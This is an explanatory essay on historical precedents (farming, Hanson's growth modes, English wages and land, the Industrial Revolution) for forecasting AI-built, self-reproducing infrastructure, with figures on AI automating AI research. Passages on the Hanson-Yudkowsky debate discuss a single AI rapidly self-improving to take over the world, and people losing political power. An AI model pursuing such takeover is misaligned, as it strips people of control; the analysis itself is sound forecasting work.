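# Past transitions in technology and organisation as analogies for AI that builds its own infrastructure

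## What it would mean for AI systems to build their own infrastructure

AI systems depend on chips, data centres, power plants, and the factories and mines that supply them. People design and build nearly all of this infrastructure today. Some economists and AI researchers expect AI systems to assist with this work at first and eventually to run a self-reproducing industry, in which factories, machines and AI controllers can together make all their own components without human labour. Nobody has ever run such an industry, so writers who want to know how fast it would grow, or whom it would enrich, compare it with the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution, the electrification of factories, the American war economy of the 1940s and the disappearance of the working horse.

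### From better software to a closed loop

The development that these writers have in mind runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves its own software. It writes code, runs experiments and finds better ways to train the next model.
2. AI designs the hardware: chips, data centres and their power supply.
3. AI directs the people who build these things.
4. AI runs the machines that build them, so that robots, excavators and cranes need no human operator.
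5. The loop closes. Factories run by AI make the chips, the generators, the robots and the machines that make all of these, and no human labour goes in anywhere.

The physical part of this sequence follows Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Forethought puts software first because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves more records to learn from, and avoids the frictions of the physical world. Directing workers comes before replacing them because it takes only cognitive skill. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch the job and advise each of them as they worked. The steps can overlap, and Forethought expects people's share of physical labour to shrink gradually.

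Forethought describes a closed loop made up of many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to be able to build a copy of itself. It suggests that humanoid robots may be common at first because today's equipment suits human bodies. A system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. An industry that made its own steel, motors and robots but bought its chips from plants with human staff would have high closure but would still have to wait for the chips.

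### How much AI research AI does

The process has plainly begun in software. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a first version of an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at AL5.

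Anthropic itself produced the figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such counts and that grading AI-generated work with AI carries its own risks. A share of tasks is also a poor guide to speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June Anthropic said human code review had become its bottleneck. The company cited Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts dominate. If people still do a twentieth of a job at the old pace, the job can't go more than 20 times faster.

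A better test is whether the models improve faster than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to staff, information about training runs and computing power, and the scores of unreleased models. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment as finding that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. METR was confident that the change did not come from faster scaling of training compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of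 the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers.

Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR's own estimate is also uncertain, and it thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and the years used as a baseline may have been unusually slow.

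Outsiders can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which seems a fair reading of where this step stands. METR nonetheless judged it plausible, in a companion paper titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

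### Growth that feeds on itself

A process can speed up for a year and then settle into a steady pace. A few terms for describing growth rates make it easier to ask whether AI research will keep accelerating.

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. At a steady growth rate of $g$ per year, it equals $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows 100% a year doubles every year. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

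In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Suppose each doubling of the quantity also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next takes 16, then 8, then 4, and the infinite series fits into 64 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the formula leaves out must end this pattern before then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this sort of bend in AI progress by fitting straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data outside the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress once without any feedback loop, so the finding is weaker support for runaway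 growth than it may seem.

The most direct attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. These economists ask when AI progress would accelerate with no further growth in human labour or computing power, a condition they call self-sustaining acceleration. They write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability, and $C$ for the capabilities of AI. Better algorithms yield more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms sooner. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. With $\dot{A}$ for the pace at which algorithms improve, progress sustains its own acceleration if

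$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The term on the left represents how existing knowledge affects the search for more. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below one, which means that ideas get harder to find and steady progress takes more and more researchers. The product beside it represents the feedback loop through AI. If the two add up to less than one, growth tapers off. If they add up to exactly one, growth is exponential, and if they add up to more than one, the growth rate keeps rising.

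Full automation of research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, however, the explosion does not happen if returns to research diminish too quickly, or if computing power, data or some remaining human task becomes the bottleneck.

Their tentative calibration puts the present loop below the threshold. To reach it, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) came into use. They think this figure has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% is based on engineers' reported gains, a kind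 of evidence that METR discounted at Anthropic, so the distance to the threshold is quite uncertain. Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with a loop below the threshold, because a company can speed up while it keeps adding chips and staff, and the threshold concerns what would happen if those stopped growing.

The calibration also leaves out infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues describe a longer loop, in which capable AI raises output or revenue, the money buys more chips, and the chips make AI more capable, but they omit it from the calibration, partly because it would be slower. Yet algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, and they warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit that power, in which case the software loop will be held back by how fast infrastructure can be built.

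### Who builds the infrastructure now

Construction companies build data centres, chip plants and power stations with human crews of electricians, pipefitters, welders and machine operators. AI tools help engineers with parts of chip design, but people still direct production in general. Forethought describes today's physical labour as a mix of work by humans and specialised robots.

Robots appear to play a small part in construction. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that today's economy has few autonomous robots and that the machine tools needed to make more are in short supply. In his account, investors starting a robot build-out would bid against everyone else for construction workers. His examples of robots' current dexterity are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. He doesn't count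 the robots on building sites, and some machines may do single tasks there, but his evidence makes it very unlikely that AI-run machinery is building data centres on its own. As of late 2026, AI assists with software and some design, people direct and carry out the construction, and the closed loop is still a projection.

How long that lasts depends a good deal on whether control or hardware limits what robots can do. Binder says the limit is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something competent steers them. On this view, an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Forethought is more cautious about timing, because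 data on physical tasks are expensive to gather and even perfect humanoid robots would take years to produce by the million.

Both accept that human labour now limits physical production. Economists call an input a fixed factor if investment cannot increase its supply, as with land, or labour in the short run. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. Binder says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could make robots that replaced workers, output could go into making more factories and robots, and growth would compound.

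This loop can grow by copying what already exists, whereas the software loop needs new ideas. That may be why Tom Davidson and William MacAskill argue, in the conversation published as Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Partial automation would also help. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This is the limit set by Amdahl's law, and it leaves room for a lot of growth. Binder assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is less obvious if it requires scarce skills.

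AI can also be seen as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. This view draws attention to diffusion, or how long a working technology takes to come into use everywhere. Binder objects that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But his evidence concerns software, so it is little guide to how quickly owners would rebuild factories.

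### What a historical comparison can supply

Some writers use the past as a reference class, a set of earlier cases from which they estimate a rate or probability for a new one. Forethought does this to estimate how quickly robots would get cheaper. In the studies it collects, production had to double between 1 and 10 times to halve costs in chemical industries, and 2 to 10 times in energy. The figure is 3 for the aggregate economy and only 0.2 for Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing. Forethought settles on 1 to 5 doublings before robots' growth rate doubles. The method is attractive because it yields a number, but that number depends heavily on which industries robots resemble, since the slowest energy technologies needed 50 times as many doublings as computer chips to halve costs.

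A precedent can also serve as evidence for a mechanism. The claim is then that a constraint held growth back, and that growth changed because people removed it. Binder's argument about labour has this form. It depends on labour being the binding constraint, on AI removing that constraint, and on no other constraint taking hold soon afterwards, but not on the new growth rate matching any earlier one. One well-understood case can be better evidence for such a mechanism than a long table of growth rates.

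Other comparisons are about delay, or about who gained and who lost. Factory electrification is a common example of delay, because factories did not reorganise as soon as they had working electric motors. Binder's examples of gains and losses are horses, which engines made surplus, and states whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. He uses them to argue that people could lose political power once governments no longer need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Whether that happens depends on who owns the machines and what holds governments to account, rather than on how fast automated industry grows.

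Binder also retells Admiral Leahy's assurance to President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The story shows that experts can be confidently wrong, but it doesn't support any particular growth rate. Even when a more substantial precedent establishes a mechanism, people can make the subtler mistake of assuming it would work at the same speed again. Farming and steam power may each have lifted a real limit on production, but how fast output grew afterwards also depended on the limits that remained.

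## The shift from hunting to farming

Farming is the oldest precedent that writers on AI and growth commonly use, and people took thousands of years to adopt it. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay on population history, puts the beginnings of agriculture at perhaps 20,000 years ago. Farming reached most places much later, and Britain only about 6,500 years ago. The economist Edward Barbier writes that agriculture took several millennia to spread through many regions. Domestication was probably slow too. Archaeologists now generally think that people sowed and harvested wild cereals for many centuries, and in some places for millennia, before the plants evolved into forms that depended on farmers.

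Foragers had good reasons not to take up farming. In *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) try to explain why people did so even though the first farmers had worse health and nutrition than the hunter-gatherers before them. Farming was also harder work. Barbier quotes archaeologists who report that hunter-gatherers need only a few hours a day to get enough food, even in very marginal environments. Many groups never switched completely to farming. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* describes foragers who traded with farming neighbours, and others who combined hunting and gathering with growing food. Some of these mixed economies lasted a very long time, although scholars often treat them as a passing stage. A few foraging economies survive today.

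Farming greatly increased the number of people an area of land could feed. Bands of a few dozen gave way to villages of several hundred, and the first cities and states arose in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, thousands of years after the first farming villages. Total output therefore grew even though the typical early farmer may have eaten worse than a forager. The best-known attempt to base a forecast about AI on the shift to farming uses total output, which reflects the size of the economy much more than how well people lived.

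### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grew at a roughly steady rate. In the May 2000 version, these modes are hunting, farming and industry.

Hanson needed estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Nobody kept such a record, so he started from a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred from population. Population is a fair guide to output for most of history because people lived near subsistence and output per head hardly changed. De Long refined the series by assuming that population grows a little faster when income per head is a little higher. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC,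 which came from 40-year-old speculations by a single author, with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC, drawn from genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points.

His first model adds up several exponentials:

$$W(t) = c_1 2^{t/T_1} + c_2 2^{t/T_2} + \dots$$

Here $W$ is world product, each $T$ is the doubling time of one mode, and each $c$ sets how large that mode is at the start. A fast mode can go unnoticed for a long time because it starts out tiny beside the slow one. Once it overtakes the slow one, the whole economy grows at its pace. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. Three look like hunting, farming and industry. The other, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning and seems to be there only because industry took over more gradually than a plain sum allows.

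The second model deals with this directly. It joins an old mode $x$ and a new mode $y$ by a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

$$W = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

If $a$ is 1, this is the plain sum again. A larger $a$ makes the handover more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it more gradual. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. The weight on the new mode is $y^a/(x^a+y^a)$, which rises from almost zero to almost one.

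| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimates $a$ at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. With those values, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, and the weight on industry does so in about 430 years. The farming transition is therefore sharp only compared with a hunting economy that doubled every 224,000 years. Hanson's explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry,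 and farms adopted industrial technology.

Dating the shift to around 5000 BC fits the archaeology better than it may seem to, because farming could have begun 10,000 or more years ago and coexisted with foraging for millennia before becoming the larger part of the world economy. Hanson reads the early farming populations as a small new economy growing steadily inside the old one.

### From past speed-ups to a doubling time in weeks

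To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. In the CES version, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years under hunting to 909 under farming and 6.3 under industry, so growth sped up about 246-fold and then about 144-fold. Dividing industry's 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by these factors gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

Hanson gets a third figure, 2.1 weeks, from the period before humans. The brain size of the largest-brained animals doubled roughly every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. He concedes that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in world product. Still, the three speed-ups give nearly the same answer, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

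The model with four exponentials is much less precise. It splits the shift from farming to industry into two smaller steps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up resembles one of the last four, the next doubling time is 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The data don't determine which model to use. Both differ from the historical figures by less than 2% on average, and the CES version, with the same number of free parameters, reduces the total squared error by only 8.5%.

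Hanson's headline estimate of the doubling time has also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message from June 1998, gave a range from one month to four years. The paper's May 2000 abstract has a doubling time "measured in weeks". By December 2000 Hanson had changed this to days, while adding that the history only "weakly suggests" it.

The most widely read version is Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that past speed-ups were between 60- and 250-fold and that an economy now doubling every 15 years or so would soon double in a week to a month. Those numbers don't quite match, because speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives about three weeks to three months. The 6.3-year figure, which the article doesn't mention, would give roughly a week to a month. Hanson also complained that the article's opening was too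 bold, and said that in his last draft the economy only "may" go through such a break.

Hanson also tried to date the next transition by supposing that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In the CES version, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Industry had already passed 9.2, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, about 16, the date becomes 2072. The four-exponential version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. These dates are too scattered to be of much use, and Hanson trusts his growth rates more than his timing.

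### How much weight the numbers can bear

Hanson ran one proper check, refitting both models to data up to 1900 and comparing the results with the century that followed. The sum of exponentials gave a 35-fold rise in world product between 1900 and 2000, close to the true figure of 37-fold. The CES version gave only 22-fold because it put the crossover to industry around 2060 instead of 2020, although its doubling time for industry barely changed (6.4 years instead of 6.3). The models did respectably as descriptions of the industrial era, but the check provides no evidence about whether a further mode is coming, since no new mode began in the test period.

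The CES version fits the quarter-century since Hanson wrote less well. Its doubling time of 6.3 years, which would take growth of almost 12% a year, is the speed that industry would reach once the old mode had faded away. The world economy has never doubled that fast. On Hanson's parameters, it should have been growing at nearly 6% a year by 2020 and still speeding up, but it has grown by about 3 to 3.5% a year this century, and so doubles in 20 years or a little more. If industry's doubling time is 20 years, the speed-up from farming was about 45-fold, and the same method gives a next doubling time of between one and five months, which is still extraordinarily fast but several times slower than Hanson's estimate.

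The hunting figure is weaker still, because it depends almost entirely on the two population estimates that Hanson substituted. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message in a March 2000 email discussion, reproduces his fit from shortly before the May revision. In that fit, the hunters' doubling time is 130,000 years, and an even slower mode precedes it. The speed-up between those two modes is only about 10-fold. Applying it to the 6.3-year doubling time would give a next doubling time of about seven months. The data also do not show that hunters grew at a steady rate. The anthropologists whom Hanson cites for his early population figures said only that they could not reject exponential growth.

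The starting date is also a choice. In the IEEE Spectrum article, the population grows from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years, most of which passed before *Homo sapiens* existed. If the same rise had instead taken place in the 300,000 years or so since our species appeared, the hunters' doubling time would be around 34,000 years, the speed-up to farming about 37-fold, and the next doubling time about two months. Nobody knows whether the population grew this way, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the account of prehistory.

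There is also no rule for which transitions to count, and with so few cases, adding or dropping one makes a large difference. The world economy has gone through two transitions in this model, and Hanson gets a third by including brains. Elsewhere he has suggested that the growth of the universe might be an earlier era of the same kind. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, a 2008 blog post, objected that anyone who looked closely could find many more shifts like these, including the evolution of multicellular life.

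The curves also don't show why growth sped up. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. For industry, he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, so specialist networks for spreading knowledge may have determined the new growth rate. These are reasonable guesses about the cause, but they don't explain why one mode should be 100 or 200 times as fast as the last. Without such an explanation, the similarity of two ratios could easily be a coincidence.

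### Labour from factories

Hanson bases his case for a faster mode partly on the curves and partly on a better argument. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he observes that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows far more slowly. Labour is the limit, as in Binder's account, so economies today have to grow mainly by innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all human workers, labour would no longer limit growth in this way.

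Economists describe the result with what they call an AK model, in which output $Y$ is proportional to capital $K$:

$$Y = AK, \qquad g = sA - \delta$$

Here $A$ is the output per unit of capital, $s$ is the share of output that people reinvest, $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out, and $g$ is the growth rate. In an ordinary economy, each added machine contributes less than the one before because the workforce does not grow to match, so growth from investment alone fades. In an AK economy, the workers are part of $K$, so returns don't diminish and growth continues at the rate $g$ until something else runs short. Hanson thinks this could plausibly let the economy double every month or so.

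Hanson made most of this argument in the 2008 article. He called human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy, and noted that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. An advance in one small sector would have little effect by comparison. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of American output.

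Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without an explosion in growth, but Hanson describes how that could change. He pictures a landscape in which the high ground is work that people do best and a rising sea is work that machines do best. So far the sea has taken a strip of shore at a time, and the people on dry land have mostly gained, because cheaper machine work made their own work more valuable. But if many human jobs lie on a wide plateau, at about the same height, a small further rise will flood them together. He expected this if machines were about as good as people at most tasks. Growth would then speed up, even if machines never became cleverer than people, because machine workers can be made faster than children can be raised and schooled, because computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because heavier use of computers would bring faster improvement.

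Farming gives this argument some indirect support. In a farming economy, more food meant more surviving children and so more workers, which means the economy turned some of its output into labour. Growth was still slow, since land was limited and a child takes years to become a useful worker. Over the last century or two, wealth has grown faster than population, and the link from output back to labour has weakened. Machine workers would restore the link without the long childhood. How fast the economy then grew would depend on how quickly factories could copy themselves, which has to be calculated from present industry. The estimates Hanson draws on also differ. In the May 2000 paper he mentions formal models of machine intelligence in which the doubling time falls to "a year or so, or even much less", a much wider range than the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks from his curves.

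Hanson is much more doubtful that AI would cause an explosion by improving its own intelligence. People can think of thousands of loops in which one thing improves another. Denser cities produce more ideas, for example, and some of those ideas make taller buildings and denser cities possible. But history contains perhaps five large jumps in growth, so nearly all such loops must fail to produce one. Anyone who favours a particular loop therefore needs a further argument for it. He has one for labour, from standard growth theory, and thinks the case for self-improving intelligence lacks one.

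### The dispute with Yudkowsky

The fullest challenge to this way of forecasting came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Hanson debated it on their blogs in late 2008, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly argued about whether a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it could take over the world. Their underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson wanted to put AI in a reference class with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky wanted to reason from how minds and machines work.

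Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community, so one group seldom gets far ahead of the rest. He added that the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely than those from earlier transitions, mainly because know-how had become easier to copy.

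Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard for comparison. He thought human brains took over the world and Engelbart's tools did not because, with the tools, each improvement added too little to the ability to make the next. His more general reply separated three kinds of problem. An engineer can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because every part of the problem is predictable. A planner estimating how long a building project will take does better to look at how long similar projects took and ignore the reasons this one will be different. But when the underlying causes change, people can't agree on which past cases are similar, so a forecaster has to think through the causes and accept a rough answer, an approach Yudkowsky called the weak inside view.

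His example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed, so it would be odd to extend it unchanged past the arrival of engineers who think a million times faster. He argued that progress should speed up, though he could not say by how much. He had the same complaint about growth modes. Hanson had not said what caused the earlier transitions or whether the same causes were still at work, and a trend without a known cause can stop, as the rise in house prices had just done.

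Yudkowsky then asked how surprised Hanson would be if Hanson's series failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, having already agreed that long-run trends are suggestive "but not strongly so". In his defence, he argued that economists' abstractions deserved more trust than Yudkowsky's, because economists had tried theirs on many different events, while Yudkowsky had worked his out for himself and few others had adopted them. On those grounds Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

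Yudkowsky is more convincing than Hanson about the curves. The farming economy grew 246 times as fast as the hunting economy for reasons that had little to do with computers or robots, and Hanson's own odds leave a large chance that the ratio does not carry over. Choosing a reference class also takes more judgement than it seems to. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* pointed out that a sum of exponentials and a single hyperbola both count as taking the outside view, but they have quite different implications.

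Yudkowsky admitted that his method has a weakness too. It predicts the direction of change but not the speed, and he could not think of a past case in which the two methods had disagreed and his kind had proved right. Both men also reasoned from causes about how human-level machines would be built, and both got the route wrong. Hanson expected the first ones to be copies of scanned brains, and Yudkowsky thought programmers were more likely to write them by hand. Developers have since got furthest by training neural networks on large amounts of data. Hanson's argument about labour doesn't depend on his prediction about brain scans, since it requires only that factories can produce workers, however those workers think. It is also an argument from causes, much closer to what Yudkowsky was asking for than to the growth curves Hanson was defending.

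## The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution turned Britain from a country of farms and workshops into one of coal mines, steam engines and factories, mostly between about 1760 and 1850. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists present research, defines it by growth fast enough to double output every 50 years or less. Doubling in 50 years takes growth of only 1.4% a year, far slower than anything Hanson or Binder expects from automated industry. The period interests writers on AI mainly because its likely cause was that industry reduced the need for land, which farming had not done even as it raised output. AI might reduce the need for labour in the same way.

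Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the time, all ruled out prolonged growth, and for good reason. Food, wool, timber, firewood and fodder for horses all came from land, and the supply of land was fixed. A growing population had to farm worse soil or work the same soil harder, so each extra worker added less output than the one before.

### The arithmetic of a fixed factor

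Economists express this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. For a farming economy it might be

$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}\,T^{0.3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $L$ the number of workers, $T$ the amount of land and $A$ the level of technology. The exponents are the shares of income that go to workers and landowners if each input earns what it adds to production. If the workforce doubles while land and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of $2^{0.7}$, or 1.62. Output per worker falls by 19%, and the next doubling lowers it by 19% again.

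In an industrial economy, machines and buildings ($K$) largely take the place of land:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}\,L^{2/3}$$

Investment can now increase the number of machines, one of the two main inputs to production, but the number of workers still depends on population growth. If the machines double and the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of only $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. Doubling output would take eight times as many machines, so growth from investment alone fades.

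AI would change this if machines could do the work in $L$ as well. Owners could then double both inputs, and output would double.

| What doubles | What stays fixed | Output after one doubling | Output after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Land | 1.62 times | 128 times |
| Machines | Workers | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| Machines and machine labour | Nothing | 2 times | 1,024 times |

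All three rows hold technology constant. The last also leaves out natural resources, so it overstates growth. If land, ores and energy sites earned 5% of income and nobody could expand them, doubling all other inputs would raise output 1.93 times, and ten doublings would raise it about 724 times. A small fixed factor therefore slows growth only a little at first. It slows growth more if the economy can't easily replace it with other inputs, because its share of income then rises as it gets scarcer.

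### What English wages and rents show

The best evidence that land really held England back comes from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, who estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. They start from the demand for labour. With land fixed, more workers means lower wages, and better technology means higher wages for any given number of workers. In logarithms,

$$w = \phi + a - \alpha l$$

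where $w$ is the real wage, $l$ the number of workers, $a$ productivity and $\phi$ a constant. Anyone who knows the slope $\alpha$ can work out productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities for the period.

To find the slope of the relationship between wages and population, Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They estimate a slope of 0.70, which means that doubling the population would cut wages by about 38%. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose a great deal. The population then grew again and wages fell, until in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity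 did not grow before 1600.

The table's land share of 0.3 looks low beside these estimates, so land was probably a tighter constraint than the table implies. In the simplest version of their model, land's share of income equals the slope, which would make it 0.70, and doubling the workforce would multiply output by only 1.23. If it is harder to substitute workers for land, as they think likely, the share is 0.46 and doubling the workforce multiplies output by roughly 1.4.

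After 1760 the workforce and the stock of capital both grew quickly. Land rents rose only modestly, though they would have soared if production had still needed land as much as before. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land was rapidly becoming less important, which they attribute to steam power. Steam engines could run on coal, and a coal mine takes up very little ground compared with the fields and woods needed to supply an economy with muscle power and firewood.

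Allowing for land's declining importance in production changes estimates of productivity growth considerably. When Bouscasse and colleagues hold land's role constant and leave out capital, they estimate that productivity grew by 19% per decade after 1810. When they include capital and let land's importance fall, the estimate drops to 5%, compared with 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800. Part of the drop comes from including capital, so it doesn't isolate the effect of land. But they attribute much of the faster output growth to land's declining importance.

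English rents may also make the escape look more complete than it was. Britain imported all its raw cotton and a growing amount of grain, both grown on land abroad, so its economy could depend on more land than it paid rent for at home.

A shift towards capital may also speed up innovation. *Capital Substitution in an Industrial Revolution* (Staley and Berg, 2012) presents a model in which people improve technology by using it, and productivity grows faster when capital has a larger share of production. Industry uses more capital than farming, so moving from farming to industry raises growth twice over. In this model, AI that replaced labour with capital would also raise growth, but the model assumes the link between capital and learning rather than testing it.

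### From land to labour

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this history to AI. In its account, England from 1600 to 1800 had an inventive new sector of towns and workshops, but the supply of land held that sector back until steam let producers substitute other inputs for land. The post compares this period with 1970 to 2022, when software grew quickly in an economy that still depended on labour. In this comparison, AI would correspond to steam.

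The argument depends on two conditions. The AI sector, meaning everything AI systems do directly through software or robots, has to grow until it makes up most of the economy. It also has to need very little labour, including the labour of its suppliers. If both conditions hold, the size of the economy no longer depends much on the size of the population. Many people already track the growth of AI, and the post proposes measuring the second condition by estimating labour's share of income along the whole AI supply chain and tracking how it changes.

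Suppose an AI company pays 20 cents of each dollar it earns in wages and 50 cents to suppliers. If 60% of the suppliers' money ends up as wages, whether at those suppliers or further up the supply chain, labour's share is 50 cents, much more than the company's own payroll suggests. A real estimate would have to cover application developers, chip designers and manufacturers, makers of chip-making equipment, data centre builders and electricity producers. Different people can study each industry without having to guess what AI will be able to do later.

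Labour's share of income can fall without any worker being replaced, because companies that sell scarce chips earn large profits. The share could fall for this reason during a boom and recover when competitors caught up. It also reflects current production, so it would show substitution as it happened but give little warning beforehand.

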